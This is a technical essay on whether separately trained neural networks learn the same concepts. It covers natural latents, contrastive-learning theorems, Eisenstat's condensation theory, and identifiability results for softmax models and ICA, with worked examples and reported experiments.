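One way to train a network for missing inputs is to hide random parts of the data and have it predict them from the rest. This rewards the network for finding information that the visible and hidden parts share, but doesn't penalise it for also keeping private information, which is found only in the visible parts. *Multi-View Factorizing and Disentangling* (2025) uses random masking to classify items that lack some kinds of data, and adds a separate training objective to remove private information from the shared features.

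Other networks have a separate encoder for each input. Karakasis and Saad describe a group of these models in which each encoder gives a probability distribution over a common latent. In one version, the network multiplies these distributions together, leaving out the factor for any missing input. This is the same calculation as for the nine sensors, where each reading contributes a factor of 9. The models assume that the inputs are independent given the latent, which means that the latent mediates. But in their standard form they have no separate variables for private detail, and the latent is not guaranteed to contain only shared information.

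**Contrastive learning** enforces agreement more directly. The network is trained to give similar codes to two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph. This is a requirement for redundancy, since the code must be nearly the same for either view. A network could meet it perfectly by giving every photograph the same code, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, contrastive training also pushes the codes of different photographs apart, which rewards codes that vary as much as possible. The codes must therefore be informative as well as robust, as the maximality argument requires.

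### A theorem about contrastive learning

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that an idealised form of contrastive learning finds exactly what the views share. In their model, a function f produces an image x from two sets of latents, the content c and the style s. The second view, x̃, has the same content, but some of its style is different. The encoder g minimises

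average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term measures how far apart the two codes are, and H is a version of entropy for continuous variables. The theorem says that the resulting code is an invertible function of the content. It contains all the information about c and none about s beyond what c itself gives. The main assumptions are:

- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each image reveals all of its content and style.
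- The latents are continuous, with a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere.
- The content is identical in both views, and every style variable has some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own.
- The encoder is smooth, and its code has exactly as many dimensions as the content, each running from 0 to 1.
- Training reaches the global minimum with unlimited data.

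Von Kügelgen and colleagues first construct an ideal code by transforming the content so that it is spread evenly over the available range, which is always possible and gives the highest possible entropy. This code is identical for both views, so it minimizes both terms. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must therefore also give both views the same code and spread its codes evenly. If its code depended on style, some changes of style would give the two views different codes. They then use an earlier result to show that a smooth function that spreads the content evenly in this way must be invertible.

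The content in this theorem is the largest redund, but it doesn't have to be a natural latent. The new style may depend on the old one, as when a distortion changes a colour only slightly, so the two views can remain dependent even when we know their content. The theorem therefore supports the step from robustness and informativeness to the largest redund, but it doesn't establish whether that variable also accounts for the dependence between the views.

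In tests on synthetic data with five content and five style variables, a model fitted to the code explained at least 98 per cent of the variation in content. It explained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, but 80 per cent when style depended on content. The higher figure is compatible with the theorem because content then predicts much of the style.

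Tests on images gave less clear results. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered objects of seven classes and trained networks on distorted versions of each picture. When the two views were small crops, the background colour could be recovered from the code almost perfectly, but the object's class only 14 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When they distorted the colours as well, the class could be recovered every time and the background almost not at all. The crops alone must have contained enough information to learn the class, since the same crops with distorted colours did. The first network probably matched its views by background colour, so learning anything else would have improved the match very little. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because class isn't a continuous variable and the number of content dimensions was unknown. But the result shows that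 a trained network can fail to learn a variable that its views share.

It also makes the predicted convergence depend on the choice of distortions, which determines what information is repeated across the views. Two networks trained on the same pictures with different distortions can therefore form different concepts.

### More views and weaker assumptions

With more than two views, keeping only the information that all of them share can discard much that is robust. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to any number of views, each of which reveals only some of the latents. Its example has four views and six latents. Two latents affect every view, and each of the other four affects three views. All four views therefore share only two latents, but any two views share four.

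Any two of these views are also enough to determine all six latents. By the rule for errors, all six could still be recovered if two views were lost or if one had an undetected error. A learner that kept only what all four views share would lose four latents that it could have recovered safely. Yao and colleagues show how to avoid this loss by using one encoder per view, with switches that select the parts of its code shared by each group of views. They prove that this recovers every shared block up to an invertible transformation, even if the block sizes are unknown.

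The loss can matter in practice. *DISCERN* (2026), which concerns medical diagnosis from several kinds of data, shows that some evidence of disease can't be recovered from what all three of its views share. A diagnostic system that kept only this shared content would be robust but might miss the disease.

Later theorems differ in how they prevent the learner from capturing only part of the shared information. Karakasis and Saad review a result by Lyu and colleagues for two views, which requires the encoders to be invertible so that they can't discard anything. Making the shared parts of the codes agree is then enough to recover the common factor, provided the common and private factors are all independent. If the number of common dimensions is unknown, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the network may encode some common information as private.

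A theorem by Karakasis and Sidiropoulos lets private factors depend on the common one. The learner must compute the same code from every view, and it picks the code that best reconstructs the views. This code can still leave out shared information. Suppose a common number g is either 1 or 2, and each view is g with its own random plus or minus sign. Ignoring the sign reveals g from either view. But the average of a view is zero whether g is 1 or 2, so knowing g doesn't reduce the squared error of the best reconstruction, and the learner may drop it. The theorem needs a further condition to exclude such cases.

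Most of these results identify shared variables only as a block. If two views share an object's size and shape, one learner might represent them separately while another mixes them in every part of its code. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner can also recover the individual variables, including those present in only one kind of data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) examines what goes wrong when the training pairs don't vary enough, and how a network's architecture can compensate. If two networks agree in such a case, the reason may be their architecture rather than anything the views share.

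### An autoencoder that separates shared and private information

Contrastive learning discards whatever the views don't share. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023) designed a network that keeps both shared and unshared information but stores them separately. A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a noisy code and reconstructs the input from it. In their version, each view has its own encoder, which produces a common code and a private code. Training penalises differences between the two common codes. It also penalises the information in every code, more heavily for private codes, which encourages the network to put shared information in the common code. Each training step uses the common code from just one view, chosen at random, so the network must be able to produce it from either view alone.

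Kleinman and colleagues prove that if the networks can represent any function, the best solution puts the largest redund in the common code. Their definition of a redund is slightly looser and allows noise, as long as both views imply the same probabilities for the redund. The proof assumes a smaller penalty on private information than the experiments used, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the experimental results.

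In the main experiment, both images in each pair showed an object of the same shape and size from the same angle, but the colours of the floor, wall and object were chosen independently for each image. The network never received labels for these factors. After training, Kleinman and colleagues measured how much information about each factor a classifier could extract from the codes.

| Factor | Same in both views? | Total information (bits) | In the common code (bits) | In the private code (bits) |
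|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three colours | no | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Size | yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The common code therefore contained about 8.5 of the 8.9 shared bits. The network was much worse at measuring how much the views shared. It estimated that the common code contained 15 bits.

A simpler set of images gave a similar separation but a less complete common code, which held only 2.9 of the 5.3 bits needed to specify a shape's angle. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable because some shapes look the same at more than one angle. When the views were two handwritten examples of the same digit, each rotated at random, the common code represented the digit and the private code represented its rotation and thickness. A contrastive network trained on the same pairs also learned the digit but kept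 no usable information about the rotation.

Kleinman and colleagues also made the private colours in the two views depend on each other. The common code still left these colours out, since neither view fully determined the colours in the other. The shared factors no longer explained all the dependence between the images, so they were a redund but not a mediator. As in the contrastive theorem, the network found the largest redund even though no natural latent existed.

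Training runs from different random starting points separated the shared and private factors in the same way. This is some evidence of convergence, but only between networks with the same architecture and division of the data into two views. All the experiments used small images or video frames, and in the main tests the shared factors were identical in both views, which real sensors seldom guarantee.

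## How the observations are divided, and many concepts at once

Both arguments assume that every learner divides its data into the same parts. A learner with limited bandwidth predicts one part from another, and a learner that may lose an input needs a definition of what counts as one input. Wentworth and Lorell build this assumption into their theorem, in which two agents agree on the probabilities of the observables. Learners that divide the same data differently can each have an exact natural latent and still share no concepts.

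Suppose D and E are independent fair coin flips, and there are three instruments. The first records D, the second records both D and E, and the third records E. Alice treats the first instrument as one observable and the other two together as another. Her natural latent is D, the only information her two observables share. Bob treats the first two instruments together as one observable and the third as another, so his natural latent is E. Alice and Bob receive the same data and make the same predictions, but their natural latents are independent of each other.

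A different division can also remove a shared variable. The two reports in the running example contain three separate bits, S, A and B, with S appearing in both reports. If a learner instead receives the same information as (S, A) and B, its observables are independent and its natural latent is a constant. Good compression removes this kind of repetition by design. The digits of a perfectly compressed file look like independent coin flips, so a learner that saw only such files would find no shared variable, however much structure the original data had.

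### Doughnuts from three boxes

A reader gave Wentworth and Lorell a more everyday example. An office receives three boxes of doughnuts each day, and somebody takes one doughnut from each. The proportion of big doughnuts is the same in all three boxes, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same proportion of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether the extra link between boxes 1 and 2 means that there is no natural latent, even though all three boxes have something in common.

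One doughnut gives little information about a proportion, so the case is easier to work through if each box holds only one kind of doughnut on any given day. Let S be the size, which is the same in every box. Let F be the flavour in boxes 1 and 2, and G the flavour in box 3. S, F and G are independent, and each has two equally likely values. The observables are X1 = (S, F), X2 = (S, F) and X3 = (S, G).

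Every doughnut reveals the size S, but S is not a mediator, because the first two doughnuts also share a flavour F and so remain dependent once we know S. This gives S a mediation error of 1 bit. The pair (S, F) is a mediator, but the third doughnut doesn't reveal F, so the pair has a redundancy error of 1 bit. Since X1 and X2 are identical, every mediator has to determine both S and F. No mediator can therefore be a redund, so the three doughnuts have no natural latent. The pair does count as a natural latent under weak redundancy, because any two doughnuts reveal it, but a learner that used it as a single concept for all three boxes would miss that F has nothing to do with box 3.

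Another participant in the discussion suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour. The three sizes have S as their natural latent, and the flavours become part of the rest of the world. People often group things by one aspect, as when they class billiard balls with planets because both are round. But the participant also saw that a learner free to split its observables as it liked could find a common variable in almost anything. A good method should find the concept of a tree in 1,000 trees but nothing in a mixture of 200 car tyres, 200 trees, 200 hydrogen atoms, 200 wallpapers and 200 philosophy papers, even though such a mixture will nearly always contain some faint correlation. The participant suggested measuring how much of the original information the chosen aspect contains, and rejecting the concept if the amount is too small. This requires a threshold, which learners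 could also disagree on.

### Whether space and time supply the division

One proposed answer is that the data already comes divided. Physical influences travel from each place to its neighbours, so the world consists of small regions of space and time that affect one another locally. Learners have eyes or cameras in particular places, so they receive their data in local pieces. They can still use larger or smaller pieces, but on this view locality settles most of what they need to agree on.

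The gas supports this answer, since any two small, well-separated chunks give the same temperature, whatever their shape. But the choice of parts can matter even for a gas. Suppose a closed room starts colder on one side and then settles to a single temperature. Because the molecules follow deterministic laws, they can now be in far fewer arrangements than the temperature and pressure alone would allow. A computer that tracked every molecule in both halves would find that the halves share information beyond temperature and pressure. Two small chunks may not share this extra information, because it depends on the arrangement of the whole gas.

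Locality doesn't resolve the disagreement between Alice and Bob, because both group neighbouring instruments. It also doesn't specify how far apart in time the parts should be, and that distance determined whether the fly's room was a useful concept.

A more serious objection is that locality determines where a learner looks but not what it measures. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and microphones record the frequencies that human ears can hear. People designed these instruments and chose what to point them at. A creature with other senses would build other instruments and obtain different observables from the same room. For example, a bicycle's colour is a redund over patches of a photograph, but it would leave no trace in a sonar recording. The translation theorem doesn't apply to two such learners, because they predict different observables.

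Learners with different senses could still share some concepts. A mercury thermometer, an infrared camera and a measurement of the speed of sound all respond to the temperature of a gas. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature, and each of Bob's observables also reveals it, though his instruments are quite different from hers. The temperature is then a redund over Bob's observables, so any latent that mediates between them determines it. Such learners should therefore share the variables that leave clear traces in both sets of sensors, but we have no reason to expect them to share the rest. Networks trained on human photographs and writing receive similar kinds of data, so agreement among them is weak evidence about learners that receive different kinds.

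Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis extend the objection to physics. To define the entropy of a classical gas, physicists count the microscopic states that look the same from outside. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists must divide their range into cells, and the size of the cells is arbitrary. The numerical value of the entropy therefore depends on a choice, but this is a weak argument against temperature, which depends only on how entropy changes with energy. For a fixed number of molecules, changing the size of the cells adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy, so the temperature stays the same.

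### A latent for every group of observables

Even learners that divide the observations into the same parts need more than one concept. Another reader pointed out that individual people would have to be independent of one another given a natural latent for "human". But children resemble each other more than they resemble adults, and members of one population resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The latent would therefore have to contain whatever the members of each such group have in common, which is far more than most people mean by "human".

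Sam Eisenstat's theory of **condensation**, published in 2025, instead allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. With three boxes, there are seven latents, one for each box, one for each pair, and one for all three together. Any of the latents may be a constant. The only rule is that each observable must be computable from the latents of the subsets that contain it.

In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Demski (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The aim is to minimize the total text the clerk fetches. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, the clerk fetches that explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.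 Moving the explanation to a separate notebook with both tags avoids this. But if that notebook also had a tag for an unrelated subject, the clerk would sometimes fetch it when it wasn't needed.

The **conditioned score** measures this cost in bits. Write Y_A for the latent of a subset A, and say that the latents of larger subsets containing A are above it. For a query Q, which is any set of observables,

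score(Q) = the sum of H(Y_A | the latents above Y_A), over every A that overlaps Q.

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches all the notebooks above it, so the notebook doesn't have to repeat what they contain.

The score is never less than H(Q), the joint entropy of the observables in the query. If we add the conditional entropies from the largest subsets downwards, the total is at least the joint entropy of the latents, by the chain rule, and those latents determine the observables in Q. Any excess over H(Q) is the sum of two quantities:

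- the dependence between the latents that the latents above them don't explain, as when a learner stores the same information in two places;
- the uncertainty about the latents that remains when the observables in Q are known, as when a learner stores information under an observable that doesn't reveal it.

To reach the minimum for every query, a learner must store each piece of information once, under exactly the observables that contain it. The doughnuts show what happens otherwise. The single-box columns omit box 2 because its scores are the same as box 1's.

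| Where the learner stores the information | Box 1 | Box 3 | Boxes 1 and 2 | Boxes 1 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doughnut under its own box | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| S, F and G under all three boxes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S and F under all three, G under box 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| S under all three, F under boxes 1 and 2, G under box 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

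The third scheme uses the weak natural latent (S, F) and wastes a bit only on questions about box 3 alone. The fourth reaches the minimum for every query, so it is the best scheme however often each query comes up, and learners with different interests have no reason to prefer different schemes.

Condensation also resolves the disagreement between Alice and Bob. If they keep the three instruments separate, the best scheme stores D under the first two and E under the last two, so each learner has both concepts. They no longer have to choose how to group the parts, but they still have to start with the same parts.

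### Thirty-six points in four clusters

A larger example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, and clusters in the same group lie close together. All four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Suppose that each cluster has nine points and that we know in advance which points belong to which cluster.

One kind of model generates the points one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. The random choices behind the first point affect all 36 points, those behind the second affect the last 35, and so on. A query about the first point fetches as little as possible, but a query about the last point fetches all the random choices. Another kind of model feeds a single random vector into a neural network that produces all 36 points together. It is efficient only for a query about the whole set, because any smaller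 query fetches the same vector.

A better scheme follows the structure of the data. It assigns the shape to the set of all 36 points, each group's position to its 18 points, each cluster's position to its nine, and each point's remaining scatter to that point alone. Only 43 of the roughly 69 billion subsets then have a non-constant latent.

Suppose the shape takes 1.6 bits, each group's position 6 bits, each cluster's position within its group 3 bits, and each point's scatter 4 bits. Answering a query about the last point then requires fetching 1.6 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 14.6 bits. With the model that generates points one at a time, it would require fetching the whole dataset, which is up to 1.6 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169.6 bits.

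Even the better scheme exceeds the minimum. A single point shows roughly where its cluster is but almost nothing about the cluster's shape, so part of the 14.6 bits is excess. The excess is smaller for a query about all nine points in a cluster, because together they show the shape quite well.

### When two condensations agree

A condensation is **perfect** if its score equals the joint entropy for every query. Eisenstat proved that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

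- Every observable in a latent's subset determines that latent by itself.
- Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of all the others except those below it.

Each latent is therefore a redund over its own subset. The other condition, which serves as mediation, is that the latents of subsets containing X1 are independent of those of subsets containing X2, given the latents of subsets containing both.

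Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two learners with perfect condensations of the same observables. For any subset of the observables, one learner's latent for that subset, together with all the latents above it, determines the other learner's corresponding collection, and vice versa.

We can prove this by applying the mediator theorem repeatedly. Suppose one of Alice's latents belongs to the subset {1, 2, 3}. X1 determines this latent, and Bob can compute X1 from his latents for subsets containing 1, so those latents determine it too. So do his latents for subsets containing 2. These two collections are independent given the latents they share, which are those for subsets containing both 1 and 2, so by the mediator theorem the shared latents determine Alice's latent. Repeating the step with X3 leaves only Bob's latents for subsets containing 1, 2 and 3. The same argument works with Alice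 and Bob swapped, and for subsets of any size.

The theorem does not guarantee that individual concepts match. In the doughnut example, Alice stores the flavour F under boxes 1 and 2. Bob could instead store there whether the doughnut is "big vanilla or small chocolate" or one of the other two kinds. Together with the size, this determines the flavour, so his condensation is also perfect, but by itself his variable gives no information about flavour. Both schemes have the same score for every query, yet most people would say that only Alice has the concept of flavour. Alice and Bob must share the size variable, except for how they label its values, because no latent lies above it.

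If the scores aren't perfect, some of the information in one of Alice's latents may be in Bob's latents for nearby subsets. Eisenstat's general theorem therefore lets us gather Bob's latents from a somewhat wider range of subsets. The remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most the sum of how far the observables fall short of revealing it and how much dependence Bob's latents leave unexplained. Each subset of Bob's that we exclude adds another error to this sum, so matching Alice's latent to fewer of Bob's weakens the guarantee.

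Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, relaxes the requirement that any one observable reveal the latent. In an "almost perfect" condensation, one can nearly recover a latent from any large enough selection of the observables in its subset. Suppose there are many dice of unknown bias, and each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals little about either die's bias, but many sums involving the same die reveal a lot about its bias. If each die affects many observables, and no two dice affect nearly the same ones, two learners' latents should match one to one. If some dice do affect nearly the same observables, a small set of one learner's latents should still determine each of the other's. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without full statements or proofs.

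The weaker result applies to a random walk, where a position moves up or down randomly at each moment. A learner could summarise the walk by recording its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Any other choice of times would work equally well, because once we know the position at a given time, the walk before that time is independent of the walk after it. Two learners that chose different times would have different latents, but each could estimate any one of the other's latents from a few of its own.

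Pictures are a harder case. Suppose one latent gives the rough shape of a tree, another gives the details of a branch, and each observable is the colour of one point. If we only see points away from the branch, we might not know the tree's overall shape. But if we need points on the branch to recover that shape, the branch's details may get mixed into the latent for the tree. We can recover the tree's shape without points on the branch when the tree is much larger, but when their sizes are closer, no single rule about how many points are enough keeps the two concepts apart.

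### From one theory to the other

Work published in March 2026 showed that any natural latent Λ gives a condensation. This condensation stores Λ under all the observables together, stores each observable under itself, and uses constants elsewhere. The score for a query Q is H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xi | Λ) over the observables in Q. If the mediation error is at most ε, that sum exceeds H(Q | Λ) by at most ε. If the redundancy error is also at most ε, H(Λ) + H(Q | Λ) exceeds H(Q) by at most another ε. The score is therefore within 2ε of the minimum for every query. In the running example, this scheme stores S under both reports and each report under itself.

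Conversely, a condensation gives a weak natural latent for any set of observables. We form it by collecting all the latents that affect two or more of them. Each remaining latent affects at most one, so the observables are independent given the collected latents. If one observable is missing, each collected latent can still be recovered from another observable it affects. When every score is within ε of its minimum, the mediation error and the weak redundancy error are each at most ε. For all three doughnuts, this method gives (S, F), the weak natural latent we found earlier.

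A strong natural latent also requires nearly all the information shared within the set to be in latents that affect every member. Boxes 1 and 2 meet this condition, with (S, F) as their natural latent, and so do boxes 1 and 3, with S as theirs. The three boxes together do not, because F is shared but affects only two of them. A single condensation can therefore contain many natural latents over different sets of observables. The uniqueness of a natural latent is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem, since a latent stored under all the observables has nothing above it.

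### What the learners must still have in common

Eisenstat calls the X's "given variables" rather than observables. Demski explains that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and that the given variables may be concepts a learner acquired earlier. The theory therefore shows how agreement on some variables leads to agreement on others, but not how learners come to share the first ones.

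An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shows how much the result depends on the choice of observables. It treated the word or part of a word at each position in a passage as one observable, and compared features extracted from the model with simply storing the text at each position separately. For the opening words of children's stories, the features lowered the score, and the best one responded to "once upon a time there was a". For passages that began at random places in web pages, the scores changed by at most about a tenth of a bit. Web pages contain many concepts, but these are rarely tied to fixed positions, such as the third and seventh words of a random passage. Phrases or clauses might have been better observables. The experiment didn't test whether two good condensations agree.

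Some sets of observables have no perfect condensation, even if learners agree on how to divide the data. For the staircase with two switches and a light, any two of the three observables are independent, so only a constant can be determined from either one alone. A perfect condensation would have to store all three separately, but a query about all three would then require reading 3 bits, although together they contain only 2. Storing both switch positions under all three observables would reduce this to 2 bits, but a query about a single observable would then require reading 2 bits instead of 1.

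The theory also depends on which kinds of effort it counts. It leaves out the effort of computing an answer from the notebooks, and it assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that the clerk fetches everything with a relevant tag. If visitors asked one question at a time and storage were unlimited, the best library would have a separate compressed answer to each question and no notebook on differential equations. Demski suggests that a limit on storage would favor shared notebooks again, because repeating the same material in every answer takes up space. A trade-off between storage and retrieval might then produce something like condensation, but he does not prove that learners facing this trade-off would agree.

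## What the training objective fixes by itself

Any two networks that learn to predict well whether a light controlled by two switches is on must represent whether it is on, even though the light is not a natural latent of the switches. The learners agree because of the training objective, not the structure of the observables. Such cases are the subject of **identifiability** theory. A model's latents are identifiable if the data and the training objective fix them up to a stated class of transformations, and the learners must be more alike when that class is narrower.

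*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run ends with the same representation, apart from the allowed transformations. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the variables that generated the data. Convergence needs only statistical identifiability, since learners could all form the same wrong concepts.

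### Gaussian latents can be rotated

Fitting the data perfectly is often not enough. Suppose u and v are independent latents, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the data are x1 = 3u and x2 = v. Alice's model uses u and v. Bob's uses

u′ = (u + v)/√2 and v′ = (u − v)/√2,

and computes the data as x1 = 3(u′ + v′)/√2 and x2 = (u′ − v′)/√2. The probability of a pair (u, v) depends only on its distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves the distribution unchanged. Bob's latents are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, and no amount of data could favour one model over the other. Each pair of latents determines the other pair, but no single latent of Bob's matches one of Alice's. The correlations between them are all 0.71 in size.

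If Bob's model can also combine latents in nonlinear ways, he could, for example, rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This would twist the plane like a whirlpool but leave the distribution unchanged.

A different objective can rule out the twists. *LeJEPA* trains a network to give similar codes to related inputs while keeping the parts of the code uncorrelated and equally variable. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses Gaussian latents that each have correlation ρ between two related inputs. A linear feature of the latents also has correlation ρ, but a feature with no linear part has correlation at most ρ². Linear features therefore match best, and the network recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection, which the objective does not determine.

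This guarantee also holds approximately. If the matching loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the other requirement holds exactly, the mean squared distance between the code and some rotation of the latents is at most

D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For example, if ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, then D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the result to some other distributions, where the error is again roughly proportional to the excess loss.

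Non-Gaussian latents can also remove the rotation ambiguity. If u and v are independent and each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which one coordinate can reach its extreme only when the other is zero. The rotated latents are therefore dependent, and a learner that requires independent latents can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to find the original directions, leaving only their order and signs undetermined.

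### Models that predict with a softmax

Language models and most image classifiers produce their predictions in the same way. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and has another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible answer y. The score of an answer is the inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

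p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all answers y′).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, their representations f differ only by a linear map. The proof compares two answers, a and b. Their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other, so

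ln(p(a | x) / p(b | x)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

The left side is the log odds of a against b, and it is the same in both models.

The staircase is the simplest case. Suppose a loose wire puts the light in the wrong state one time in ten, and each network represents the switches by a single number, f(x). The log odds that the light is on are ln 9 when the switches differ and −ln 9 when they match. In each network, f(x) must equal these log odds divided by a constant. Both networks therefore represent the light in the same way, except perhaps for scale and sign.

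With M numbers in the representation, we need M pairs of answers. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M differences g(a) − g(b) in the first model, and L′ the matching matrix in the second. Then

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every input, so a single linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

The last step requires L and L′ to have inverses. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. The answers must differ from one another in enough ways to use every dimension of the representation. If the answers' vectors all lay on a plane in three-dimensional space, a network could move f(x) at right angles to the plane without changing any prediction. The condition needs at least M + 1 answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and a representation of roughly a thousand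 numbers, so it has more than enough answers.

The result is so strong because, under the diversity condition, the last layer is the model's log odds in another coordinate system, so it can't contain variables that the predictions don't reveal. Wentworth's system that encrypts its inputs could hide its workings in earlier layers, but it would have to decrypt them by the last layer. A linear map preserves anything that a weighted sum can extract, but it can change distances and mix the individual units.

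Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches this ideal. They measured similarity by **canonical correlation analysis**, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate most strongly. A mean canonical correlation of 1 means one representation is a linear function of the other. For small classifiers with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, the mean correlation rose to nearly 1 during training. For networks trained to match patches of photographs, it rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and found the models' last layers were much more alike than three of their earlier layers were. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they don't make identical predictions, but it would lead us to expect this pattern.

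### Earlier layers

The guarantee extends to an earlier layer only if there is a limit on what the layers after it can do. Nelson and colleagues consider two networks with identical outputs, in which these later layers barely change the distances between nearby points. Points that are close together in the outputs must then have been about as close in the earlier layer. Since both networks have the same outputs, their earlier layers differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error.

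The error bound grows quickly with distortion. If the later layers can stretch or shrink local distances by a factor of 1 + L, the bound is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is 0.14 at 1 per cent distortion and 0.46 at 10 per cent. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in a large network. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, where they could control it, reducing the distortion made separately trained copies more alike.

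They also compared larger networks, including two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. After the best rotation, the average mismatch between the two autoencoders was 11 per cent of the width of the representation. ICA achieved 59 per cent of the improvement from this rotation without using one network to align the other. For two copies of Pythia, a small language model, it achieved only 25 per cent.

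The directions that ICA finds can also be useful. Nelson and colleagues used a network trained on microscope images of cells to detect whether a gene had been altered, and tested the detector on plates of cells it had not seen. ICA gave slightly better results than a random rotation of the same codes for all six genes. For *MTOR*, the score was 0.705 with ICA and 0.679 with a random rotation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that the directions correspond to real biological differences.

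### Concepts that differ between classes

A linear map or a rotation can still mix one concept with another. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which individual concepts match. The learner sees observations with class labels, such as pictures of animals labelled by species. Each class affects some concepts and not others, and the concepts are independent once we know the class. The paper doesn't assume any particular distribution for the concepts or any formula for how they produce the data.

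Their main condition, structural diversity, is that each concept must stand out in some comparison. At least one class must involve the concept, and a set of other classes must lack it while covering all the remaining concepts. Suppose there are four imaginary species and three concepts:

| Species | Horns | Stripes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |
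| D | yes | yes | no |

Species C has stripes and wings but no horns, A has horns and wings but no stripes, and D has horns and stripes but no wings, so the condition holds for all three features. Any two learners that fit the data perfectly therefore have matching concepts for these features, though the order of the concepts and the scale of their values may differ. Concepts unrelated to species, such as the lighting, match only as a group, not individually.

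The theorem also requires the learner to use no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. The learners therefore need the same class labels and a preference for sparse links, which together account for much of their agreement. In the earlier contrastive result, the shared information came instead from two views of the same thing.

When the condition fails for some concepts, a learner may still recover others. If sharks and turtles both live in the ocean but only turtles have shells, comparing them separates the shell from every feature of sharks. The comparison may not separate a shark's sleek body from its hunting. If every breed of dog were defined only by barking and being furry, no comparison between breeds could separate those two features.

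In synthetic tests, Zheng and colleagues recovered the true concepts more accurately when the data met their conditions than when they didn't. They also applied the method to five sets of real images, where it found concepts such as the sleeve length of pullovers, the heel height of boots and whether a flower was in bloom. These results are weaker evidence, because Zheng and colleagues had no true values to compare them with and highlighted the concepts that varied most. Some concepts in pictures of faces remained mixed.

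### When predictions agree only nearly

Separately trained networks almost never make exactly the same predictions. For softmax models, even very similar predictions may not be enough, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

Their counterexample is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Each answer has a vector pointing in its own direction, and the inputs with that answer form a cluster around that direction. A second model arranges the clusters and their vectors in a different order around the circle. No linear map can turn one order into the other, unless the second is the first rotated or reversed. If all the answers' vectors are made longer in both models, the models become almost certain of the correct answer for every input. Their predictions therefore become almost identical, while the clusters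 stay where they are.

In a numerical version, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

The log odds of unlikely answers explain this. Suppose two models classify a picture of a truck. One gives "ship" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "horse" 1 in 100 million, and the other reverses the two. Both give "truck" the same probability, about 99.99 per cent. The KL divergence between the two models is only 0.0013 bits, because it weights each disagreement by how likely the answer is. But their odds of "ship" against "horse" differ by a factor of 100 million, and the representation has to encode those odds.

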